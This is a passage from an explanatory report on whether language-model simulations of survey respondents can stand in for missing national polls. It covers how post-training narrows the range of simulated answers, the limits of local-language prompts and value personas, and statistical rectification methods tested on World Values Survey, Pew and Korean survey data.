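The country's name accounts for the whole gain, and the other details, if anything, made the result worse. Wang also gave every respondent a wrong country. On the 29 questions whose scale ran in the same direction as the wording, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong one. The model clearly used the name, but the mislabelled respondents didn't match the named country much better than their real one, probably because the rest of the profile hinted at where they really lived.

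Within each country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the real people they stood for. The median correlation was never above 0.028. A regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, although Wang gave it an advantage by fitting it to the survey answers themselves. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation among a country's simulated people was random, so a simulated Finnish pensioner and a simulated Finnish student would differ mostly by chance.

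Matching a country's average answers more closely did not guarantee a closer match to individual respondents. Across the 42 questions, the simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. Individuals were simulated poorly in both countries, but less poorly in Israel (0.077) than in Switzerland (0.014).

Training could easily produce this error. Online text often describes how much Finns trust the police, but it much less often connects a particular Finn's views with her schooling, income and household. Wang suggests that the models reproduce what people say about a country rather than what its residents say about themselves, which would explain why the simulated answers were good on trust in institutions and bad on health, income and safety. The bad results are weak evidence for this, because the questions on health, income and safety also had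 scales that ran in the opposite direction to their wording.

Those scales caused a separate failure. The models ranked the 30 countries in the wrong direction on 11 questions, ten of which had reversed scales. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was −0.82. Survey respondents had seen a card with labelled answers, but for most questions the models got only a range of numbers such as "1-5" and had to guess which end meant agreement. Once Wang labelled both ends in words, the gap between questions with reversed scales and the rest closed. A researcher who made this mistake in a data-poor country would have no survey data with which to detect the reversal.

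Labelled scales also raised the median individual correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions that Wang retested, so the format explains part of that weakness too. Results from the simulated Global Preference Survey are partly the opposite, since its models reproduced differences by age, sex or cognitive skill better than differences between cultures. A model probably relies more on the country's name when the name carries a familiar stereotype about the question, as it does for Europeans' trust in parliament but may not for patience.

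Wang's results come from English prompts, two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and a well-documented continent. They also show that averaging the surveyed figures of a country's regional neighbours, without a language model, estimated its national averages much more accurately than Qwen did. The average error was 5.6% of the scale, against 18% for Qwen, and the neighbours' average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

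### When the average hides a minority

Suppose 100 people rate how safe they feel at home on a scale from 1 to 10. Eighty answer 7, and the other 20, who belong to a persecuted minority, answer 2. The table compares their answers with those of two simulated publics.

| | Answers | Average | Standard deviation | Share answering 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80 answer 7, 20 answer 2 | 6 | 2 | 20% |
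| Simulation A | 100 answer 6 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Simulation B | 50 answer 8, 50 answer 4 | 6 | 2 | 0% |

Both simulations match the real average exactly, but neither includes the fifth of people who are frightened. Simulation A's dispersion ratio of 0 reveals a problem, but Simulation B has a perfect ratio of 1. A simulation can therefore have the correct spread of answers and still misrepresent how people disagree.

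The digital twins that Pew Research Center built of its American panel lacked minority answers of this kind. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened among the real panellists. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, or ten hours or more, though 7% of Americans report one or the other. About 98% of the twins thought China gained more than the United States from trade between them, a view that 42% of Americans hold. The twins agreed with one another too much, sometimes on a middling answer and sometimes on an extreme one. They often avoided the ends of a scale, but all of them said China's influence was growing, against 62% of real people.

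### How training narrows the answers

Developers build a chatbot in two steps. Pre-training on a vast amount of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, first with examples of good replies (instruction tuning) and then usually by rewarding the replies that raters prefer. The truthful answer to a survey question depends on who is replying, but an assistant is generally trained on one good reply to each request.

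In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tracked the spread of answers through these steps, using the Llama 3.1 70B base model and the Tulu 3 models built from it. The personas were based on World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries. Each described a person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad values in about 60 words. The test covered six questions and 10,000 respondent-question pairs. Ziaei also tuned one model further on real answers to 15 other survey questions. In the table, accuracy is the share of simulated answers that exactly matched the real person's. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

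| Model | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained model tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

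Instruction tuning removed about half of the spread and raised accuracy by less than one point. It also opened a gap between Western and other countries that the base model did not have. Tuning on the survey improved accuracy but widened that gap. In the final model, the ratio was 0.70 to 0.87 in the Western countries, 0.25 in Kenya, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria.

The base model was also inaccurate because its answers varied too much, and some of that variation must have been noise. Its answer distributions were still closer to the human ones than those of any other model in the study.

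A model can be accurate without reproducing the spread of real answers, because the most common answer is often right. Someone who always gave the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Choosing the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2% of the time, but everyone in a country would then give the same answer. Ziaei tried to fix this by rewarding a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for giving answers in proportion to how common they were among real people. The ratio fell from 0.70–0.73 under the earlier versions to 0.21, because the model could get the highest reward by always giving the most common answer.

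The most extreme case is a question on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, which matched 79% of them. But Kenyans gave an average of 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. GPT-4o's answers to this question didn't vary either. The likely reason is that post-training teaches models to give the socially acceptable reply, which is desirable in an assistant but makes them very poor at simulating attitudes to domestic violence.

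Other work supports the link with post-training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites several studies in which models' replies became less varied after post-training, and adds that heavier training makes models harder to steer towards other perspectives through the prompt. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from a Pew survey of Americans. The base models reproduced the range of answers better in every comparison. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between political, religious and income groups, roughly doubling them, and made each group more uniform.

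One possible explanation from Grief-Albert and colleagues is that a post-trained model simulates a voter the way a helpful assistant would play one, so every persona is filtered through the same character. They accept that post-training may instead simply make output less random. In either case, post-training seems to leave the model's knowledge intact, because most of the post-trained models did better than their base versions when they had to state the percentages directly.

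But post-training can't fully explain why simulated answers vary too little. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical models also reduced the spread of answers, because any model that predicts individuals' answers from a few facts will keep its guesses near the average. Removing the safety training from two language models increased the spread in one and reduced it in the other.

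### Why more randomness doesn't bring the minority back

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If the model gives option *i* a probability *pᵢ*, then at temperature *T* it chooses that option with probability

*pᵢ*^(1/T) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/T)

At temperatures close to 0, the model always picks the likeliest option, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities. Ziaei's main results used 0, so respondents with the same persona always got the same answer. One might expect a temperature of 1 to restore the missing variety.

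Raising the sampling temperature hardly increased the spread of answers. In the survey-tuned Tulu model, only 3.7% of answers changed, and the dispersion ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. This would be expected if training had already moved nearly all of the probability to one answer. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. At a temperature of 1, about 97 of every 100 synthetic respondents would choose the same answer. A temperature of 2 would cut that to about 80, but the extra dissent would come from flattening the model's probabilities and would be unrelated to how many people really dissent. Ziaei didn't test temperatures above 1 or measure the probabilities. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled their post-trained models at 1.5, and the replies were still far more alike than those of the base models.

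Ziaei next mixed two models, taking 95% of answers from the survey-tuned Tulu and a random 5% from Qwen 3.5 9B. Ziaei calls Qwen "unaligned", meaning only that it was not tuned on the survey, since its developer had already instruction-tuned it. On answers set aside for this test, the overall ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36 and Ethiopia's from 0.18 to 0.26.

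Even these gains may overstate how well the method works. If 95% of simulated Kenyans answered 1 to the question on wife-beating and a random 5% answered 8, the standard deviation would be 1.53, just over half of the real figure. The ratio would rise from 0 to 0.52 even though the simulation contained no information about which Kenyans condone violence or how many do. The mixed answers did move slightly closer to the real distributions overall, so the added spread was not pure noise.

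GPT-4o did recover the spread on that question when Ziaei had it give a distribution of answers and then drew each respondent's answer from that distribution. The ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. But on the importance of family, where almost everyone agrees, the ratio overshot to 2.02, and accuracy across all six questions fell by 12 points.

### How much can six questions show?

Other researchers have also found, with different surveys and models, that post-training narrows simulated answers, so this finding doesn't depend on Ziaei's six questions. The gap between Western and other countries has less support. It appeared in all the non-Qwen post-trained models Ziaei tested, which came from several developers, but it was at most 0.08 in the Qwen models. All the prompts were in English, and none of the test questions was about economic life.

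The figure for Nigeria is the least reliable because it averages just six ratios, including the zero for wife-beating. A seventh question with a ratio of 0.80 would have raised it from 0.11 to about 0.21, which is still very low. Two of the six questions also fed into the value scores that Ziaei used to write the personas, but leaving them out showed a greater loss of spread, with an overall ratio of 0.43.

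The ratio could not have reached 1, because the personas don't contain enough information to tell real people apart. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor of each persona's average answer would have a ratio of 0.31 in Nigeria, and concludes that the model discarded differences the personas support. That is probably right, but a model that correctly gives each persona's most common answer can also fall below 0.31 if most Nigerians of every description give the same answer.

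### People who have no opinion

Pew Research Center told its synthetic respondents that it was realistic not to know about some topics, but they chose "not sure" only 4% of the time on opinion questions that offered it, compared with 16% for real people. They also did too well on 13 factual questions, answering about 80% correctly, while the human panel got around half right. On one of these, 98% of the synthetic respondents answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of Americans.

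Both errors are consistent with how developers train these models. A model is trained on far more text than any respondent has read, and post-training rewards it for being useful, which usually means giving an answer. It therefore has to imitate ignorance, and Pew's twins did so rather unconvincingly. When they didn't answer a factual question correctly, they nearly always said they were not sure rather than giving a wrong answer.

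The missing "not sure" answers matter most for subjects few people have thought about, such as how an AI model should behave. In a country where no pollster has asked about this, nobody knows how many people have a view, and a simulation would give nearly everyone an opinion.

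## Can the errors be corrected without the missing surveys?

So far, the errors can be corrected only to a small extent without the missing surveys. Changing the language of the prompt or training the model further on local text requires no survey, but the gains were modest and accuracy fell for some countries. The remedies that worked better used real answers from people in the country. The only remedy that reliably removes the average error requires real answers to the same question the researcher wants to simulate.

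### Remedies that need no answers from local people

The easiest remedy is to ask the question in the local language. In the Jordanian example from Jian and colleagues, switching from English to Arabic reduced Qwen2.5-72B's error on the choice between freedom and security from 90 points to about 11.

Few results were this dramatic. Jian and colleagues prompted eight models in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, in a comparison covering 27 countries. Accuracy usually rose, but it fell for the Llama-3 models in Arabic-speaking countries and for Qwen2.5-3B in Spanish-speaking ones. Four models, including GLM-4-9B, improved about equally in all three languages. The other four improved mainly in particular language groups, which shifted the advantage from English-speaking countries to another group. These included ChatGLM3-6B, which had been the most even model with English prompts.

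Chinese, Arabic and Spanish are also among the most widely spoken languages. Someone simulating the Central African Republic would want prompts in Sango, and good results in Arabic are weak evidence of how well a model handles Sango.

A developer can also train the model further on text in the local language. Jian and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six published versions of it, each trained further on a mixture of English and one other language. Average accuracy rose for all six languages, but the Arabic version gained 3.4% in Morocco and 0.9% in Egypt and lost 1.2% in Jordan. These changes are relative, so if accuracy started at 0.64, the score of the chat version of Llama-2-7B, Morocco's gain would be about 0.02. The Arabic version was trained on the same text for every Arab country, and that text may have been more relevant to Morocco than to Jordan.

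Preference training was even less useful. Jian and colleagues trained five models on pairs of replies in which either a person or a GPT model had marked the better one. Most of the resulting models were no more accurate than before, and their accuracy usually varied as much or more across the 59 countries. Human labels preserved accuracy better than GPT labels did. The poor results are unsurprising, because the labels showed which reply was better for an assistant to give and contained no information about opinion in any particular country. Labels from Jordanians or Ghanaians might help more, but this experiment did not test them.

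A researcher who has a census but no opinion survey can also write more detailed personas. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) simulated about 8,000 invented South Koreans from a data set published by the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA drew each person's age, education, occupation and region from official statistics, and a language model then wrote a matching background, hobbies and tastes. Kim and Cho asked these simulated people which digital services they used, such as streaming, messaging and generative AI.

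Adding the life stories to each persona's age and sex reduced the average error for groups defined by age and sex. It fell from 22.3 to 18.3 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 22.1 to 15.1 for EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG. But both models were still less accurate than assigning the national average to every group. That method had an error of 11.6 points, though it requires a survey to find the national average.

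### Borrowing answers from an existing survey

Personas can also describe people's values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* builds such personas from the World Values Survey. To simulate Moldovans, a researcher samples real Moldovan respondents and turns each one's answers on subjects such as religion, authority and family into short descriptions. The model then answers new questions as someone with those values, and the average of its answers across all the personas is the national estimate.

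The study tested 12 models on 35 questions in ten places, most of which have unusual combinations of values. For most pairs of model and place, using value personas was more accurate than naming the country or describing demographics. The gains were largest in places where models usually do badly, such as Ghana, so the accuracy gap between Ghana and Britain narrowed. Accuracy levelled off after a fairly small number of personas, so the method takes little computation once the survey exists.

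Adding the country's name to a value persona made only a modest difference, which suggests that the survey answers had already supplied most of the information about the country that the model lacked. But many of the test questions were about religion, family and politics, which the value descriptions already cover. Knowing a person's religious values helps predict whether they think religion is important, but it may not help much in predicting how they want an AI model to behave.

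Even with these personas, the simulated answers varied too little, so the study added a correction for spread. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution of answers, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The correction multiplies each option's probability by a second factor that puts the average back:

*qₖ* ∝ *pₖ*^(1/T) · e^(β*rₖ*)

Here *pₖ* is the model's original probability for option *k*, *rₖ* is the option's number on the scale, and β is the value that keeps the average unchanged. The invented example below uses a four-point scale.

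| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original answers | 5% | 80% | 12% | 3% | 2.13 |
| Temperature of 3 | 18% | 44% | 23% | 15% | 2.36 |
| Temperature of 3, average held | 25% | 47% | 19% | 9% | 2.13 |

The study fitted the temperature for each question to human answers on all the other questions. This brought the spread of synthetic answers much closer to that of real people's answers. This adjustment cannot show whether a real minority chose option 4, because the extra 6% comes from the formula.

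Jian and colleagues used existing surveys more directly. Before asking the model a question, they told it how the same group of people had answered three other questions. In one prompt, they told the model that well-off Ethiopians aged 18 to 24 had a 62.5% chance of calling friends very important and a 100% chance of saying the same about religion and about work. They then asked how important family is.

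This was the most effective remedy tested. It raised accuracy for every model except Llama-2-7B and made accuracy more even across countries for almost all models. GLM-4-9B's inequality index fell from 0.0486 to 0.0255 when simple keyword matching selected the three questions. The corresponding standard deviation in accuracy across countries fell from 0.036 to about 0.02, and poorer countries improved most.

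The choice of questions mattered. In one variant, the search used a version of the question that the model had expanded in its own words. With Qwen2.5-7B, this made accuracy depend more on national income than it had with no extra information. When Jian and colleagues simulated Mexicans' trust in people of other nationalities, keyword matching moved the answers towards the real ones, but searching with the expanded question moved them back towards the model's original guess. The model's assumptions had probably influenced which evidence it received.

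Survey facts can also make a model less accurate, as they did for GPT and Gemini in Powdthavee and Geiger's climate test. Powdthavee and Geiger supplied one fact about a related but different question, whereas Jian and colleagues supplied three answers from a much narrower group, some on nearly the same subject. If people's views on friends, religion and work are already known, predicting how important family is to them is close to filling one gap in an otherwise complete survey.

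### How rectification works

Rectification uses a small sample of real people to measure the simulation's error and then removes that error from the estimate. Statisticians call the main version prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a researcher simulates 5,000 people who represent a country's adults, and 60% of them agree with a statement. Interviewers then ask a random sample of 200 real adults whether they agree, and 90 (45%) do. The researcher also writes a persona for each of the 200 and simulates their answers, and 124 of the personas (62%) agree. The simulation is therefore 17 points too high for these 200 people. Subtracting 17 from 60 gives a corrected figure of 43%.

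As a formula, the estimate is the simulated mean plus the average gap between the real and simulated answers:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)

Here ŷ is a simulated answer and y is a real one, each coded as 1 for agreement and 0 for any other answer. The first sum is over the N = 5,000 personas, and the second is over the n = 200 people in the sample.

The simulation lowers the estimate by only two points, from 45% using the interviews alone to the corrected figure of 43%. The sample's personas agreed slightly more often than the population's (62% against 60%), which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many people inclined to agree.

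A random sample of 200 gives an unbiased estimate without any model, so the reason to add a simulation is to make the estimate more precise. Whether it does so depends on the variance:

Var(θ̂) = Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n

With 5,000 personas, the first term is only 0.00005. The second depends on how often people and their personas give different answers. Suppose they differ in 20% of cases, or 40 out of 200. To match the totals above, 37 personas must agree where the real person doesn't, and three must do the reverse. The variance of the gap is then 0.20 − 0.17², or 0.171, and the standard error of the corrected figure is about 3.0 points. The interviews alone have a standard error of 3.5 points, so adding the simulation makes the estimate more precise.

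Now suppose that the personas and the real people disagree in 35% of cases, with the same totals of 90 and 124. The corrected figure is still 43%, but its standard error is about 4.1 points. That is only as precise as 150 interviews without the simulation, so the researcher would have done better to ignore it. The break-even point in this example is about 27% disagreement. Personas whose answers were unrelated to the real people's would disagree with them 51% of the time, so a simulation can be much better than chance and still make the estimate worse.

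### Giving the simulation less weight

The remedy is to multiply every simulated answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ)

Var(θ̂) = λ² Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λŷ)/n

A weight of 1 gives the estimator above, and a weight of 0 gives the plain average of the interviews. The weight with the lowest variance is

λ = Cov(y, ŷ) / [(1 + n/N) Var(ŷ)]

which the researcher estimates from the people in the sample. It is higher when real and simulated answers rise and fall together from person to person. The table shows what it does in the example.

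| How often person and persona disagree | Interviews alone | Full weight | Best weight | Standard error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 points | 3.0 points | 0.64 | 2.7 points |
| 35% | 3.5 points | 4.1 points | 0.33 | 3.3 points |

In the second case, the loss becomes a small gain, and the estimate moves from 43% to 44.3%, closer to the interview result. If the simulation were useless, the best weight would be about zero, and the researcher would lose almost nothing by including it. Some loss would remain because a weight estimated from a small sample will be slightly wrong.

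When personas far outnumber interviews, the largest possible gain in effective sample size is r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across individuals. Synthetic respondents tend to predict individuals poorly even when their averages are good, so the gain is usually small. Even the median correlation of 0.079 that Wang found with clearer answer scales would make 1,000 interviews only as precise as about 1,006.

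### What a hundred interviews can add

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested rectification on three survey questions, using American data. One asked 8,500 people to list everything they had eaten in the past 24 hours, from which the researchers calculated calories. The other two, from a Pew Research Center panel, asked how people's standard of living compared with their parents' and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. For each question, the correction used real answers from 100 people.

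Krsteski and colleagues produced the simulated answers in four ways, using three small open models and GPT-4o mini. The errors in the table are percentages of the true average, so an error of 50% on a true average of 4 means the estimate is off by 2. The last column shows how many more interviews would have given the same precision, as a range across the three questions.

| Source of the simulated answers | Error without correction | Error with tuned weight | Gain over interviews alone |
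|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 55.6% | 4.3% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
| Personas based on each person's past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 1.0% to 14.2% |
| Model tuned on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Model tuned on other American polls | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% to 1.9% |

Most of the fall in error comes from the interviews. The average tuned weight was about 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of 100 people's answers. If answers about living standards had a standard deviation of 1.2 on their six-point scale, the average of 100 interviews would miss the true average by about 3% without any model.

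The last column shows what the simulation added. In the best case, it was equivalent to 14 extra interviews on top of 100, and in several others to only one or two. With the full weight of 1, the simulation reduced the effective sample by between 32% and 43% on average. The gains with a tuned weight shrank as the human sample grew from 50 to 200.

Party affiliation alone might have worked better than the simulated answers on the Supreme Court question. Krsteski and colleagues report that it had a correlation of 0.51 with people's answers. Using party instead of the simulated answers in the same correction should have added as much precision as about a quarter more interviews, whereas the best simulation added only as much as 2.6% more. The prompts included each person's party, so the models had this information but used it poorly.

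Researchers who have human answers must also decide how to divide them between training the model and correcting its estimates, because the correction is valid only if it uses people whose answers were not used in training. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the diet question, the error was lowest with 20% used for training and 80% for correction. They recommend keeping most of the answers for correction, though they treat the exact shares as specific to their data. Researchers who plan to ask the model further questions have more reason to train it, because the correction changes only the final estimate and leaves the individual simulated answers biased.

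A correction that improves the national estimate can still make the estimate for a particular group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet data, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction moved everybody's simulated answer by the same amount, which was too much for women, whom the model had already simulated fairly well. Estimates for five other groups, defined by race or income, improved. In a country where a model describes city dwellers well and villagers badly, a single correction could likewise overcorrect the estimates for city dwellers, and the researcher would need enough interviews in both places to notice.

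### Correcting a simulation of South Korea

Kim and Cho tested how many interviews a correction needs and whether it lasts. They used the Korea Media Panel Survey, which had 8,693 respondents in 2024, as their benchmark. They divided people into 14 groups by age and sex, used part of the survey to learn the simulation's errors, and used the rest to test the correction.

The correction had to vary with age. Gemini seemed to associate digital services with young people, and it underestimated streaming by 64 points among people in their sixties. Subtracting the same amount from every group reduced its average error only from 18.3 to 14.2 points. EXAONE's errors were more uniform across ages, so the same correction reduced its average error from 15.1 to 8.4 points. Kim and Cho then varied the correction along a curve across age groups, choosing the curve separately for each question. Using answers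 from 2,598 real people, this reduced the error to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for EXAONE.

But those 2,598 people had answered the questions themselves, and using each group's real average, without a language model, gave an error of 3.6 points. The table shows how the comparison changes with fewer interviews. "Smoothed" means Kim and Cho pulled each group's average towards the pattern across all groups, which reduces noise in small samples and also requires no language model.

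| Real people available | Their answers alone | Their answers, smoothed | Corrected Gemini | Corrected EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| About 250 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| About 430 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| About 860 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 2,598 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

With 80 interviews, the simulation reduced the error by 1.4 to 2.3 points compared with the smoothed answers. This advantage was gone by 430 interviews for Gemini and by 860 for EXAONE. These thresholds are for 14 separate groups, and the simulation would stop helping after far fewer interviews if only one national figure were needed.

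The simulation may be more useful for a group that interviewers can't reach. Kim and Cho left out one group at a time and estimated it from the others. The corrected models had errors of 6.2 and 5.7 points, compared with 8.6 for a regression on the real answers. The teenage groups make this result less reliable, because all the simulated teenagers were 19 and the real ones were between 10 and 19. Without those groups, EXAONE's error was still lower than the regression's (4.8 points against 6.1), but Gemini's was slightly higher (6.7 against 6.2).

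The correction did not carry over to the next year. When Kim and Cho applied the corrections from 2024 to simulated answers for 2025, the errors were 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE, compared with 6.7 for reusing the 2024 survey unchanged. The old survey was more accurate even though the share of people who used generative AI had risen from 13.7% to 31.6%. A researcher whose last good survey is a year or two old should therefore probably start from its figures, even when a corrected simulation is available.

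Researchers also can't assume that a correction for one question will work for another. In 2024, Gemini overestimated the use of generative AI by 26 points and underestimated the use of short videos by 40. Small changes to the questionnaire can also alter the error, so a correction learned with one wording can be badly wrong for another. The survey described short videos as an "OTT" service, a term that Koreans associate with subscription services like Netflix. When Kim and Cho removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's personas who said they watched short videos rose from 32% to 77%.

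### Which remedies presuppose the missing survey?

| Remedy | What it needs from the country |
|---|---|
| Prompt in the local language | A translated questionnaire |
| Further training on local text | A large body of text in the language |
| Personas with life stories | Recent population statistics |
| Value personas | A survey of people's values |
| Answers to related questions | A survey on nearby subjects, broken down by group |
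| Rectification | Answers to the same question from a random sample |

The table omits preference training because the version Jian and colleagues tested used no country-specific data and didn't work.

A researcher can apply the first three remedies without an opinion survey but needs one to tell whether they have helped. Arabic prompts improved most models but made the Llama-3 models worse. Training on Arabic text helped in Morocco and did harm in Jordan. Jian and colleagues know this because they had survey answers from those countries. Without such answers from Eritrea, nobody could tell whether a remedy had helped or done harm there.

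Value personas and related answers require a survey of the country, but the survey doesn't have to include the question being studied. They suit a country that has taken part in the World Values Survey but has never been surveyed about AI. They may even work with an old survey, because people's values probably change more slowly than their use of technology. The tests don't show whether an old survey would work, because the answers in the prompts and the answers used to check the results came from the same survey data. Neither method can be used for a country that such surveys have never covered.

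Rectification requires a small version of the missing survey. Two hundred interviews cost less than the 1,200 or more of a standard national poll, but they still require a translated questionnaire, interviewers who can travel safely and a sampling frame. If all 200 people come from a list of phone numbers, the corrected figure is right only if the model's error is the same for people without phones. That is not safe to assume, because Pew's twins of Americans who rarely go online were less accurate than its other twins.

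## When is a simulation better than no survey?

A simulation is better than no survey when its mistakes would do little harm and real answers will soon follow, as when a researcher is testing a draft questionnaire. If people are going to quote the simulated figure, it should also be more accurate than other estimates a researcher could make without a new national survey, and often it isn't.

### Why accuracy in surveyed countries may not carry over

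Measuring a simulation's error requires a survey to compare it with, so any claim about its accuracy in Eritrea is an extrapolation from surveyed countries like Ethiopia and Kenya. This would be fairly safe if pollsters chose countries at random, but the wars and censorship that keep them out can also change what people believe and how much they write online. Poor countries with surveys may therefore be easier to simulate than those without, and testing on more surveyed countries would not reveal the difference.

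A margin of error doesn't account for bias in the model's answers. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true figure is 40% but the model's answers average 60%. A handful of simulated answers gives an interval too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, the interval narrows around 60% and no longer contains the true figure. Ten thousand answers would give a margin of about one point either side of 60%.

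One method takes similar questions that real people have already answered and finds the largest number of simulated answers at which the confidence intervals still contain the human result often enough. After scaling, that number also indicates how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's. But the method works only if the new question resembles the old ones. Someone using it for Eritrea would have to calibrate it on surveyed countries and assume that Eritrea resembles them.

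### Pretending that a surveyed country has no survey

The closest substitute for a real check is a held-out-country test. The researcher sets aside the answers from some surveyed countries, fits the method to the others, and predicts the withheld answers before looking at them.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models on World Values Survey results from 46 countries. For each of 150 questions, the models learned to match the share of people in a country who chose each answer. The researchers held out about 60 questions on politics, eight African countries and 11 countries with medium GDP (Nigeria and Morocco were in both groups).

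The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores, measured as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better. In the last column, the prompt named a random country instead of the right one.

| Test | Without training | After training | After training, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
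| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

Training helped a great deal in countries the model had not been trained on, but most of the improvement was not specific to those countries. On familiar questions in Africa, the score rose from 0.650 to 0.826 even when the prompt named a random country, so about three quarters of the gain came from learning how people around the world tend to answer those questions.

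Cao and colleagues also tested an average of the 46 training countries, which contains much the same information, and report a score of only 0.509 for it on the familiar African questions. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.826, because such an average should be close to the best guess one can make without knowing the country. There may be a problem with how they built that baseline, so the model's higher score is only weak evidence in its favor.

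On new questions, the trained model scored 0.783 in the African countries and 0.777 in the countries it had been trained on. Training on a country's answers to 150 other questions gave no visible advantage. This is encouraging for unsurveyed countries, because leaving a country out of the training data made little difference to the score, but it also suggests that the model had learned little about any particular country.

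*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. On the European Social Survey's questions about values, its trained version of Qwen3.5-9B had a divergence of 0.014 for new countries, 0.024 for new questions and 0.038 when both were new. Both would be new for someone who wants to know how Eritreans think an AI model should behave, and Eritrea is much less like its surveyed neighbours than a typical European country is like its own.

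Cao and colleagues also tested their models on a separate Pew survey. In the medium-GDP countries, Llama picked the most popular answer on 57% of questions after training, up from 45% before. The predictions still varied less from country to country than real answers do. The researchers advise against using language models to simulate survey results today, even models trained for the task. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

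The African test was harder for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, because the training data included no sub-Saharan neighbour. For Egypt, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, it included other Arab countries (Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon). Even so, accuracy on familiar questions was highest for Ethiopia and Nigeria, where the simulation predicted the most popular answer correctly close to 80% of the time. Like every test of this kind, this one was limited to countries that pollsters had managed to survey.

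### When the answers are already online

Holding a country out of this training doesn't remove it from the model's earlier training data. The World Values Survey results that Cao and colleagues used came out in 2022, two years before Llama 3. That earlier data may include a table of Kenyan answers, in which case a good score partly measures memorization.

Keeping published results out of training data is difficult. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new test data into repositories, forums and derived data sets, and larger models memorise more of their training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which even altered versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as the originals. Similarly, a news article reporting that nearly all Iraqis trust their families could help a model answer the survey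 question, even if the article doesn't include the survey's table.

Published survey results in a model's training data inflate its accuracy only for the countries they cover. If a model's average error is 8 points in surveyed countries, and would have been 11 without the published results, then 11 points is the better guess for its error in a country that nobody has surveyed.

If a developer has released a model's training text, researchers can search it for the test data. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) does this with OLMo-2, a fully open model, to check whether the model was trained on a set of unpublished documents. Most developers don't release their training text, and a search for exact matches would miss paraphrases.

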